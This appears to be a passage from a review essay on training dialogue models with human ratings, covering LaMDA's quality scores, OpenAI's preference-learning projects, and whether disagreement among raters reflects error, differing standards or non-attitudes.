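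To rank machine-written replies, Gao and colleagues also needed a measure of human-likeness. They trained another model to distinguish real replies from random and machine-written ones, and multiplied its score by a weighted sum of the three engagement scores. To set the weights, they showed people 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies and asked which they would prefer to send or receive. Five people judged each pair.

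The combined score matched people's preferences 79.2% of the time, compared with 62.9% without the human-likeness score. The weight on direct replies was negative, so for a given level of votes and expected exchange length, people liked a reply less if it seemed likely to draw many separate answers. The researchers used the score only to choose among replies, without changing the model that wrote them, but suggested using it as a reward in later work.

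### Scoring named qualities

Google's LaMDA, a dialogue model with 137 billion parameters, learned from ratings of specific qualities. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, had crowdworkers hold 6,400 conversations with the model and asked five other crowdworkers to judge each reply. The instructions defined three qualities:

- **Sensible:** the reply is "completely reasonable in context". Raters who were in doubt had to answer no.
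- **Specific:** the reply relates closely to this conversation and would not fit dozens of others. "That's nice" fails as an answer to "I love tennis".
- **Interesting:** the reply would probably "catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity", or is insightful, unexpected or witty.

A reply counted as having a quality if at least three of the five raters said it did. Raters judged specificity only if they had found the reply sensible, and interestingness only if they had also found it specific.

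Specificity was meant to discourage bland replies. In earlier work, a simple program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" had scored 70% for sensibleness. The researchers added interestingness because a reply can be sensible and specific but still dull. For example, if someone asks how to throw a ball, a dull reply is to pick it up and then throw it.

LaMDA learned to predict the ratings as well as to write replies. It wrote several candidates, discarded any that it predicted raters would find unsafe, and ranked the rest by

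3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Suppose a bland reply has probabilities of 0.98, 0.20 and 0.05, and a livelier one has 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30. Multiplying the first probability by 3 and adding the other two gives the bland reply a score of 3.19 and the livelier one 3.45, so the user sees the livelier one. The researchers chose the weight of 3 because it worked well in their tests.

They also used the predicted ratings to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million in the original training data, and trained the model further on those. Together, these steps raised the share of replies that raters found sensible from 80.2% to 92.8%, specific from 49.8% to 77.1%, and interesting from 15.8% to 23.2%. The final version, which could also look up information, raised the share of interesting replies to 25.7%.

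Thoppilan and colleagues made interesting replies a goal in their own right, separate from getting people to continue the conversation. They did not examine patterns of disagreement among their raters, so a reply that three raters found witty and two found silly counted the same as one that all five found witty.

LaMDA's researchers tested the model for usefulness but did not train it on ratings of helpfulness. They gave it two roles, Mount Everest answering questions about itself and a music recommender. Raters counted a reply as helpful if its information was correct and they found it useful. Fine-tuning raised the share of helpful replies from 18% to 65% for Everest and from 31% to 57% for music. Training for quality, safety and use of sources seems to have made the replies more helpful too.

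### Repetition without raters

Repetition was easier to turn into a training signal, because a computer can detect it. Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, gave a language model a second output that estimates whether each possible next token is acceptable. The two outputs combine as follows:

P(next token) ∝ P_language(token) × P_acceptable(token)^γ

The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1, and γ (gamma) sets how much the second output counts. Suppose the language output gives "sports" a probability of 0.5 and "music" 0.2. Because "sports" would repeat an earlier phrase, the second output gives it 0.1 and "music" 0.9. With γ at 1, the products are 0.05 and 0.18, so "music" becomes more than three times as probable as "sports".

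To train the second output, the researchers had GPT-2 write text and automatically labelled the tokens in repeated sequences. They tested the method on continuing ordinary text, not on conversation. A combined repetition score fell from 74.8 to 20.5, about the same as the 21.0 from banning repeated three-token sequences. Unlikelihood training on the model's own text did slightly better, at 16.3. Some of the improvement came from writing less, since the average length fell from 51 tokens to 30. With the length fixed at 52 tokens, one version of the method scored 36.0.

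Arora and colleagues used the same design to train a dialogue model on replies that people had marked as contradictory or consistent. A separate classifier classified 92.1% of the model's replies as consistent, up from 77.0%.

### From several scores to one choice

Baidu researchers collected preferences while people were writing training examples. In *Towards Boosting the Open-Domain Chatbot with Human Feedback* (2022), Lu, Bao and colleagues showed annotators seven replies from a Chinese chatbot at each turn. The annotator could select one, revise one or write a new reply. The researchers assumed that the annotator's final reply was better than the chatbot's other suggestions, and that those suggestions were better than a random reply from the dataset.

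The model learned to write the annotators' replies and to score replies in that order of preference. When talking to people, it wrote several candidate replies and used the highest-scoring one. Raters then read conversations the chatbot had with itself and judged from 0 to 2 how willing they would be to have a long conversation with it. The average rose from 1.24 for the original chatbot to 1.60 after training on the annotators' replies alone, and to 1.86 with the preference scores as well.

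Lu and colleagues gave two reasons for using one overall preference where LaMDA's developers had collected several ratings. Separate ratings cost more, and raters find it hard to agree on fine-grained qualities. With an overall preference, raters don't have to agree on what "interesting" means, but they may still disagree about which reply is better.

OpenAI researchers had already been working with overall preferences for several years. The approach came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. People without special expertise watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, without ever writing a formula for good behaviour. They judged less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it new behaviours, such as backflips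 for a simulated robot.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* applied the method to text in 2019. Raters read an excerpt from a book and picked the best of four continuations. The researchers asked them to favour "positive and happy" text in one task and "vividly descriptive" text in another. Raters learned these standards partly from about 50 examples that the researchers had labelled.

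After the model was trained on 5,000 such choices, raters preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive text and 86% for descriptive text. The researchers also trained a model to score highly on an automatic classifier of positive product reviews. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices to this one in 77% of cases, so the classifier's scores evidently didn't match people's judgements of what makes a story happy.

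In both tasks, raters still judged a particular quality. For summaries, they had to judge overall quality, which caused problems in the 2019 project. The researchers told raters to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying. After training on 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences most of the time. Raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people 84% of the time for news articles and 96% of the time for Reddit posts. But they liked summaries that just copied the first three sentences even more.

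Copied sentences are usually accurate, and the researchers suspected that some raters were checking for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. They concluded that the raters were not judging the quality the model was meant to learn.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) returned to the problem with the same basic method, asking raters to select "the best summary of a given Reddit post". According to the instructions, a good summary is shorter than the original but keeps its essence and serves the same purpose. In 61% of comparisons, raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to ones written by people. For a model about ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The researchers also collected separate ratings of accuracy, coverage and coherence, but used them to evaluate the summaries, not as rewards.

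*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) brought the method to general-purpose assistants and introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine replies to each prompt, so each ranking gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. The prompts covered many tasks, including answering questions, writing stories and chatting.

OpenAI asked raters to check that replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". In borderline cases, it told them to consider which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. When the three aims conflicted, raters were told to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

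Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to its predecessor, GPT-3, which was the same size, about 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Usefulness had become a training reward, but as part of an overall judgment rather than a separate score.

### Recognising quality without defining it

The case for overall preferences is that people can recognise a good reply even if they can't define what makes it good or write it themselves. For example, few people could control the joints of Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots well enough to demonstrate a backflip, or write a formula for one, but almost anyone can see which of two attempts looks more like a backflip.

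There is good evidence that quality in conversation is hard to define. The formulas of Li, Monroe and colleagues missed obvious faults, and the chatbots that Jaques and colleagues trained on measurable signs of enjoyment were worse than the original chatbot.

The evidence that people cannot write good replies is weaker. LaMDA's replies scored higher than crowdworkers' on interestingness, and Thoppilan and colleagues say that very interesting replies are hard to write, but they also warn that the crowdworkers had little training and no financial incentive to write well. Lu and colleagues' annotators accepted a suggested reply unchanged 18% of the time and otherwise revised a suggestion or wrote their own. For small talk with the chatbots of 2022, people could often improve on the model's replies, and the main advantage of comparing replies was that it took less effort than writing them. The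 argument for comparisons is stronger for tasks that most raters could not do themselves, such as writing a difficult computer program, but raters may also find it harder to tell which answer is right.

Asking raters for an overall preference gave developers one signal for any task. They could use the same procedure for a poem, a summary and a medical question without first listing the qualities that matter for each. Raters could also weigh qualities differently from case to case, whereas a fixed formula would apply the same weights to everything.

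Developers who collected only overall preferences no longer knew why a reply had won. LaMDA's developers could see which quality was low and work on it, and they could change the weights without collecting new ratings. In the example above, raising the weight on sensibleness from 3 to 6 would give the bland reply 6.13 and the livelier one 6.00, reversing the result. With overall preferences, each rater applies their own weights and nobody records them. Two raters who in effect weight sensibleness at 3 and 6 will choose different replies here, even if they agree exactly on how sensible, specific and interesting each reply is.

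### Rewards in 2025 and 2026

Developers now describe combining several reward signals. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 describes automatic checks for mathematics, code and logic, where answers can often be verified, and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness on more general requests. OpenAI disclosed in May 2025 that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in an update to GPT-4o.

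Models now do some of the judging. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution describing how it wants Claude to behave, and explained that Claude uses the document to create training data, including rankings of possible replies. Developers who do this have to write down some of their standards, but the model must still decide how to apply them when two replies are good in different ways.

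## Two views of disagreement among raters: error or different standards

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the contractors who compared replies for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some researchers think raters share a standard for good replies but sometimes misjudge which reply meets it. Others think raters have different standards, so two can disagree without either making a mistake.

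### The case for error

Comparing replies for hours is tiring, and raters skim, misread questions and overlook false statements. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read two replies before choosing one. Annotators who agreed were more likely to have re-read the text, while those who disagreed were more likely to have switched between the replies at least twice. The paper interprets this switching as indecision. If that is right, some disagreement comes from doubt rather than taste, although two evenly matched replies could cause both the doubt and the disagreement.

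Raters who share a standard should nearly all agree when one option is clearly better. For *DramaGrow* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well language models judge drama, five people compared 135 pairs of scripts. At least four of the five chose the same version in 114 pairs, whereas random choices would produce that much agreement in only about 51.

When raters do make mistakes, averaging can remove many of them. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, recalls a livestock competition in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. The guesses that were too high cancelled out those that were too low.

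A majority vote does the same for a choice between two replies. Suppose one reply really is better, each rater picks it 75% of the time, and the raters' mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three out of five raters pick the better reply is

10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ = 0.264 + 0.396 + 0.237 = 0.897

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five raters are right. If each rater is right 75% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time with five raters and 95% with nine. The Marquis de Condorcet published a general version of this argument in 1785.

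Developers can improve on a simple vote by giving more weight to more accurate raters. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes a classic method that Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979. The method estimates the right answers from the votes, uses those answers to estimate how often each rater is right, reweights the votes and repeats until the answers stop changing. With two options, a rater who is right a proportion p of the time gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, slightly more than the combined weight of five raters who are right 60% of the time, who get 0.41 each. Studies cited in *Judging with Confidence* found that such methods can produce high-quality labels from non-experts and do better than majority voting.

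Hiring more raters does not help if they all make the same mistake. In OpenAI's 2019 summarisation project, some raters seem to have favoured copied sentences because these were easy to check, and adding raters who used the same shortcut would not have corrected the result.

The InstructGPT project provides the best-known evidence that raters share a standard. OpenAI screened the raters who supplied its training data, partly by testing whether they agreed with its researchers on a labelling task. It also hired a second group who were not screened and supplied no training data. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. Its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than members of the first group did, so the screening does not explain the agreement.

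The researchers also divided the training raters into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. These models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. If every rater had their own standard, the models should have done much worse on the held-out group.

### The case for different standards

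Kucharski contrasts judging the ox's weight, which a scale could settle, with judging emotions. If one person thinks a statement expresses gratitude and two others think it expresses approval, the first person is not wrong just for being outvoted. Those who believe raters have different standards think judging a reply is often more like judging an emotion than judging an ox's weight.

Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers on steering language models with human feedback, including 50 that used the feedback to train large language models. Many of the 50 aimed for "high-quality" or preferred output, with little discussion of whether people agree on what that is. The survey's examples include Arora and colleagues' work on repetition, Lu and colleagues' on coherence and engagingness, and the LaMDA project's on interest,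 all described above.

Most of the papers relied on fewer than 100 people to guide or evaluate their models. For one Anthropic dataset, 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback. Only nine of the 50 papers documented their raters well. Twenty careful raters may be enough if people share a standard, but otherwise the model learns those raters' tastes. The survey showed that many developers had not looked into how much raters disagree, although some, including InstructGPT's, reported agreement rates. It did not measure the disagreement itself.

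An idea from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau may explain why so few people questioned the goal. An "empty signifier" is a word with no fixed meaning, which people with different aims can all support because each fills it in differently. In *The Empty Signifier Problem*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to the "alignment" of AI with human values, and in their survey they extend it to words such as "helpful".

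Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to apologise to their sister. One rater thinks a helpful reply is a finished message, ready to send, while another thinks it should first ask what happened. Both would have said beforehand that chatbots should be helpful, but choosing between the two replies requires a more specific idea of what "helpful" means. If the instructions don't define it, each rater will. Raters' agreement that chatbots should be helpful is therefore poor evidence that they will agree on which reply is better. Finding out how often they define "helpful" differently requires data.

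Researchers who study how people label text had been making a related case for years. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) disputed seven "myths" of human annotation, starting with the belief that every example has one correct answer. Aroyo and Welty asked people what relation a medical sentence expressed between two terms. Everyone agreed about a sentence that called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. People disagreed about another, which said that antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War, so DDT was used against the insects that spread typhus. A reader can infer from this sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, but it doesn't say so. The disagreement reflected that ambiguity, which a single label would have hidden. Aroyo and Welty also found that more detailed guidelines raised agreement without raising quality, because annotators had to give answers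 they might not believe.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave this research a common name, "human label variation", which means differences between labels that are all plausible. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the different views cannot all be right, and uses "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention. One study Plank cites found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

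Labels can vary because the text is ambiguous, even when annotators apply the same standard. Two recent papers give evidence that annotators themselves differ. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examines four annotators who judged how one sentence relates to another. Their pairwise kappas were between 0.31 and 0.41. One annotator chose "neutral" most often, while another chose "contradiction" most often. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) concludes from a case study that disagreement came largely from stable differences between annotators, and that certain pairs consistently agreed or disagreed.

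Both papers concern labels rather than choices between replies, and a rater's consistent habit could come from misunderstanding the task. But the labels had definitions, while raters who choose the "better" reply often have much less guidance.

### Why agreement rates cannot decide

Two sets of raters could each favour a detailed reply over a brief one 75% of the time for different reasons. In the first set, everyone shares a standard by which the detailed reply is better, but each rater recognises this 75% of the time. In the second set, nobody makes mistakes, but 75% of the raters like detail and 25% like brevity.

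Two raters from the first set agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Two raters drawn at random from the second set agree if they have the same taste, which also happens with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Correcting for chance doesn't distinguish the two sets, since the same correction applies to both. Asking more people once each doesn't distinguish them either, because the votes split in the same way.

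| What researchers measure | Shared standard, each rater right 75% of the time | Tastes split 75 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| How often two random raters agree | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| How often a majority of five picks the detailed reply | 90% | 90% |
| How often a rater repeats their own choice | 62.5% | 100% |
| How often the same two raters agree over many such comparisons | About 62.5% for every pair | Always for some pairs, never for others |

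The 90% from the averaging argument is therefore the chance of finding the better reply if raters share a standard, but only the chance of finding the more popular one if their tastes differ. In the second case, a quarter of people will still prefer the other reply. Dawid and Skene's method doesn't solve this problem, because it treats a rater who prefers brief replies and keeps voting against the majority as someone who is nearly always wrong. It gives that rater a negative weight, so their vote for the brief reply counts as evidence for the detailed one.

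The test on InstructGPT's five groups of raters has the same weakness. If each group had the same mixture of tastes, a reward model trained on four groups would learn to favour detail. It would then predict 75% of choices correctly for those four groups and for the fifth. The small fall in accuracy shows that the groups resembled one another, but people within each group could still have had different tastes. The second set of raters, who supplied no training data, came from the same vendors as the first, so they may have been similar people.

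Raters can also agree about which model is better while disagreeing about particular replies. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, studied a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between replies from six models. The two groups' judgments produced the same ranking of the models. But on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too, the groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha estimates that with 20 models, switching from one group to the other would almost certainly change the ranking.

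Jha's result makes a shared preference for InstructGPT weaker evidence that experts and crowdworkers share a standard for replies, but it doesn't show that their standards differ. If all four raters shared a standard and each was right 82% of the time, independent mistakes would lead the two groups to pick opposite winners in about 9% of such cases, leaving ties aside. Jha also reports that the groups disagreed at least as often when the models were further apart in quality, which seems to count against the idea that raters agree when differences are clear. But a much better model can still give a worse reply to a particular prompt.

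High agreement doesn't prove that a rating scheme is sound or that raters share a view, either. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of researchers who classified television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on agreement and reached a high rate, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes how workers can agree without sharing a view, because those who fear losing their pay may guess what the client wants and hide what they think.

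The two imagined sets of raters behave differently when each person is asked the same question twice. Raters who share a standard but err at random repeat their choice 62.5% of the time, while raters with different tastes always repeat theirs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), real raters asked again after three days chose the same side in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called a reply much better, and in 58.6% of the cases where they had called it slightly better.

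The test can make errors look like taste. A rater who wrongly assumes that longer answers are more accurate will make the same mistake both times, and a rater who remembers their first judgment may repeat it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the same person may judge differently under different conditions, so a changed judgment doesn't necessarily mean that either one was careless. Some researchers also doubt that a rating records a preference at all.

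A second test is to follow the same raters over many comparisons. If they differ only through random mistakes, every pair of equally careful raters should agree about equally often. If they have different tastes, those who like brevity, for example, should keep agreeing with one another and disagreeing with the rest. Aroyo and Welty used this idea to identify low-quality workers, applying the label only to those who consistently disagreed with the crowd and also generally failed to agree with any other individual worker.

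However, there may be no clear line between good and bad raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that raters' consistency in judging harmfulness varied by degree, with no separate group of bad raters to remove.

Developers often lack the data for either test. Most InstructGPT comparisons had only one rater, to save money. Jha considered two other public datasets but could not use them because one had a single participant for each conversation and the other gave only scores combined across raters. In their survey, Kirk and colleagues recommend attaching an anonymous rater ID to every piece of feedback, which would at least let developers look for groups of like-minded raters.

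### Disagreement depends on the question

When a rater disagrees with the others, whether that is a mistake depends partly on what the developer asked. In their paper on empty signifiers, Kirk and colleagues classify feedback projects by whether they ask raters for a general verdict or for judgments of named qualities, and by who decides what the words mean. The table gives an example of each combination.

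| What raters judge | The developer defines it | Raters interpret it themselves |
|---|---|---|
| A general verdict | OpenAI's 2020 project asked for the best summary and explained what a good summary does | A public website asks visitors which of two models gave the better answer |
| Named qualities | LaMDA's instructions defined sensible, specific and interesting replies | An Anthropic project in 2022 let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant |

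If the developer defines a quality such as engagingness, a rater who departs from the definition has made a mistake, at least for that project. Researchers who let raters interpret the quality themselves may want to study how their judgments differ. A definition doesn't remove differences in taste, because whoever writes it chooses the standard, and other people, including the model's users, may still disagree with it.

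Some qualities also leave more room for interpretation than others. Kraus and Kroll describe a scale that runs from things anyone can count, such as how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, to judgments that draw on a person's own beliefs and experience, such as whether a remark is sexist. Patterns that instructions can describe well but not completely, such as what an image shows, fall in the middle. Kraus and Kroll treat disagreement mainly as error at the countable end and increasingly as information towards the other, while warning that every task produces some mistakes.

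Disagreement about repeated phrases is mostly error, while disagreement about engagingness mostly reflects different standards, with coherence somewhere between. Disagreement about overall preference is harder to classify because it combines all these qualities. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) draws on the history of machine translation to argue that overall quality is often too abstract to rate. People may rate a fluent text highly even if it contains false statements. Asking about each quality separately helps only partly, because the ratings still tend to be correlated.

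Saphra and colleagues also report that pairwise comparisons of translation systems often failed to produce a consistent order. Random mistakes can cause this, but so can different standards. Suppose three raters rank three replies from best to worst, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the group has no favourite, and collecting more votes will not produce one if the three rankings are equally common.

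### If a developer can release only one model

A developer has to release one model, and the InstructGPT researchers say that no system can suit everyone's preferences at once. The developer might therefore follow the majority without asking why raters disagree. That is reasonable for serious faults, since hardly anyone wants a chatbot that repeats itself or talks nonsense. When the choice is closer, the developer still needs to know the cause of the disagreement.

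If raters are making mistakes, the developer can improve the data by training them better or collecting more votes. If they have different tastes, more votes will only measure the split more precisely, and the choice of raters matters much more. Suppose 60% of one vendor's raters like detail, but only 40% of another's do. With enough votes, the two groups' results would clearly support opposite conclusions. Munir and colleagues cite a study in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury changed 14% of decisions about whether comments were toxic.

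The reply most users prefer may not be the best one to give everyone. Suppose 75 out of 100 users would rate a detailed reply 6 for satisfaction and the other 25 would rate it 0. A short reply that offers to give more detail would get a 5 from the 75 and a 6 from the 25. The detailed reply wins the vote by 75 to 25, but its average satisfaction is 4.5, compared with 5.25 for the short one. The InstructGPT paper similarly suggests that when text particularly affects a minority group, a developer may want to give more weight to raters from that group.

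A single model can still give different people different replies. A user can ask for a shorter answer, and the InstructGPT paper suggests models that can follow the preferences of particular groups. Other researchers have developed ways to keep disagreement in the training data instead of settling it by majority vote.

The cause of disagreement also affects what a developer can truthfully tell users. Suppose raters prefer a new model's replies to the old model's 75% of the time. If the other 25% of votes were mistakes, the new model could be better for everyone. If those votes came from a quarter of raters who consistently preferred the old model, and users' tastes are split the same way, the update has made the chatbot worse for a quarter of users.

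## The view that a rating may not record a preference

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that each rater has a preference and that the rating records it. Researchers who blame disagreement among raters on mistakes assume both, as do those who blame it on different standards. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers must ask what the ratings measure before asking how to combine them. A rater with no view about two replies still has to click on one, and in the data that click looks the same as a firm preference.

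Their argument draws on about sixty years of research by political scientists and psychologists into why people answer survey questions they have no opinion on.

### Four kinds of response

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers asked them the same political question months apart. They seemed to have no stable opinion to report. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Later work found that people give these answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that results change sharply when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. Well-informed people also give such answers to questions they have not thought about before.

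People also form preferences while they are answering, based on whatever stands out at the time. In experiments from 1971, people chose one gamble over another but then put a higher value on the one they had rejected. In other experiments, people made different choices when they read about a 90% survival rate than when they read about the equivalent 10% mortality rate. A preference formed this way shows something about what the person cares about, but it may not hold in another context.

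A measurement artifact comes from the rating task itself, as when a rater misunderstands the scale or tends to pick whichever reply comes first. A genuine preference reflects the rater's values or tastes. It should persist over time and when the question is reworded, predict what the person chooses, and fit their views on related matters.

| Kind of response | How to test for it | Suggested treatment |
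|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Ask the same question again later, and look for large changes where there is little to have a view about | Leave it out or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Ask the same thing in different words, and see whether the answer changes | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Swap the order of the replies, or look for high scores given to obvious failures | Fix the task or screen the raters |
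| Genuine preference | Check that the answer survives these tests and fits the rater's other answers | Train on it, and preserve differences between people |

The tests do not separate the four kinds cleanly. A rater who changes their score may have had no view either time, or may have constructed a different one each time. Ghafouri and colleagues use the content to decide between these. They think a routine greeting gives people almost no basis for a preference, while a reply about a controversial celebrity gives them several things to weigh.

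Inconsistency may not be a problem, because a rater who picks reply A 75% of the time may have a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model allows for. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such choices is often reasonable if the rater is weighing real considerations. They object when the rater has no preference, or when the choices depend on something irrelevant, such as the wording of the question.

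Irrelevant influences on raters can distort a reward model more than random answers can. Suppose 60% of choices are considered, and 80% of those favour reply A over reply B. If raters choose at random for the other 40%, A's share is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68%. The reward model learns a smaller difference between the scores, 0.75 instead of 1.39, but still scores A higher. If raters instead always give the other 40% to B because it sounds more confident, A's share is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. The reward model then learns to score B higher, and collecting more votes of the same kind would not correct this.

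### When raters read the same word differently

Psychologists distinguish the quality they want to measure from the question they use to measure it. A question has measurement invariance if it works the same way for different groups of people. If it does not (non-invariance), an average across the groups mixes answers to effectively different questions.

Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have just lost their job. One reply explains the rules for unemployment benefits, another offers sympathy, and a third lists phone calls to make that day. When a developer asks which reply is most helpful, each rater picks a different one. A month later, each rater picks the same reply as before, even though the replies are in a different order.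 All three pass the consistency checks because each consistently applies a stable preference.

This resembles the case for different standards, but it may need a different solution. If all three raters would agree on which reply is most informative and which is most supportive, the developer can define "helpful" or ask about each quality separately. If they still disagree about what a chatbot should do for someone who has lost their job, they differ in their values, and a better question will not resolve the disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that personalised models may then be appropriate.

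Researchers can find such differences in interpretation by interviewing raters about how they understood the question. They can also use differential item functioning analysis, which compares people from different groups who answer most questions alike and looks for questions that the groups still answer differently. Ghafouri and colleagues did not run either check on the data they analysed, so their example shows how raters could misunderstand one another but not how often they do.

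### Inconsistent scores in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets. The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models. Participants rated replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good and steered many of the conversations towards personal values and controversial subjects.

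*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The raters judged requests to a chatbot, not its replies, and the researchers chose mostly borderline cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues paired similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

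The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. The 673 pairs come from many people rating the same seven pairs of prompts, and in four of the seven the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater had given the higher score to the prompt the researchers considered more harmful.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56.4% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. The opening turns of PRISM's conversations contain roughly 40,000 pairs of different models' replies to the same prompt, so the 56.4% may largely reflect raters scoring good replies higher than bad ones.

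In a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which one person scored identical replies, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated a friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could seem either balanced or evasive. A third gave 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt.

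These cases show that people sometimes score the same reply very differently, but they can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are. The researchers selected only inconsistent ratings and then classified them by judging whether a stable preference was plausible.

The design of PRISM may also explain some of the differences. People scored each reply alongside others, so the same greeting might look better or worse depending on what appeared next to it. After the first turn, both replies came from the same model, so some of the identical replies may have been on the screen together. Four of the nine examples Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50, which could mean someone left the slider in the middle. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of scale adds noise to each person's ratings.

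Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of seven pairs of prompts in the PluriHarms data made the same request in different words. A rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The rate was 5.0% for a pair of harmless questions about the education of bank executives and 24.2% for a pair of requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person gave 100 to one of the reactor requests and 0 to the other. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a rater could reasonably think that "ignoring alarms" sounds worse than suppressing an automatic shutdown.

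### Whether inconsistent raters change the result

To see how inconsistency affects pooled ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and theme they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random groups of the rater's scores

Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. If a rater's scores for prompts about privacy have a variance of 400 and random groups of that rater's scores have an average variance of 800, dividing the first by the second gives a ratio of 0.5. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary about as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. Most raters had an average ratio below 1.

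The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores averaging 13.2 points higher than the other half's. The researchers also simulated a small labelling project by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote, with 50 as the cutoff for "harmful". Using only the more consistent raters changed the majority label on 17 of the 150 prompts, and using only the less consistent ones changed it on 11.

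Ghafouri and colleagues summarise these results by saying that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Both figures seem too high. Seventeen prompts out of 150 is 11.3%, and the 18.6% appears to come from adding the 17 and the 11. The 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

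The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency. Li, Mire and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so one theme can include both an innocent question and a dangerous request. A careful rater should score these far apart, which raises the ratio. A rater who scores every mention of self-harm as highly harmful will have a low ratio for that theme and count as consistent. This could also explain why the "consistent" raters found the prompts more harmful. If so, removing the other raters would discard some of the most discerning judgments.

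### Which faults an overall score picks up

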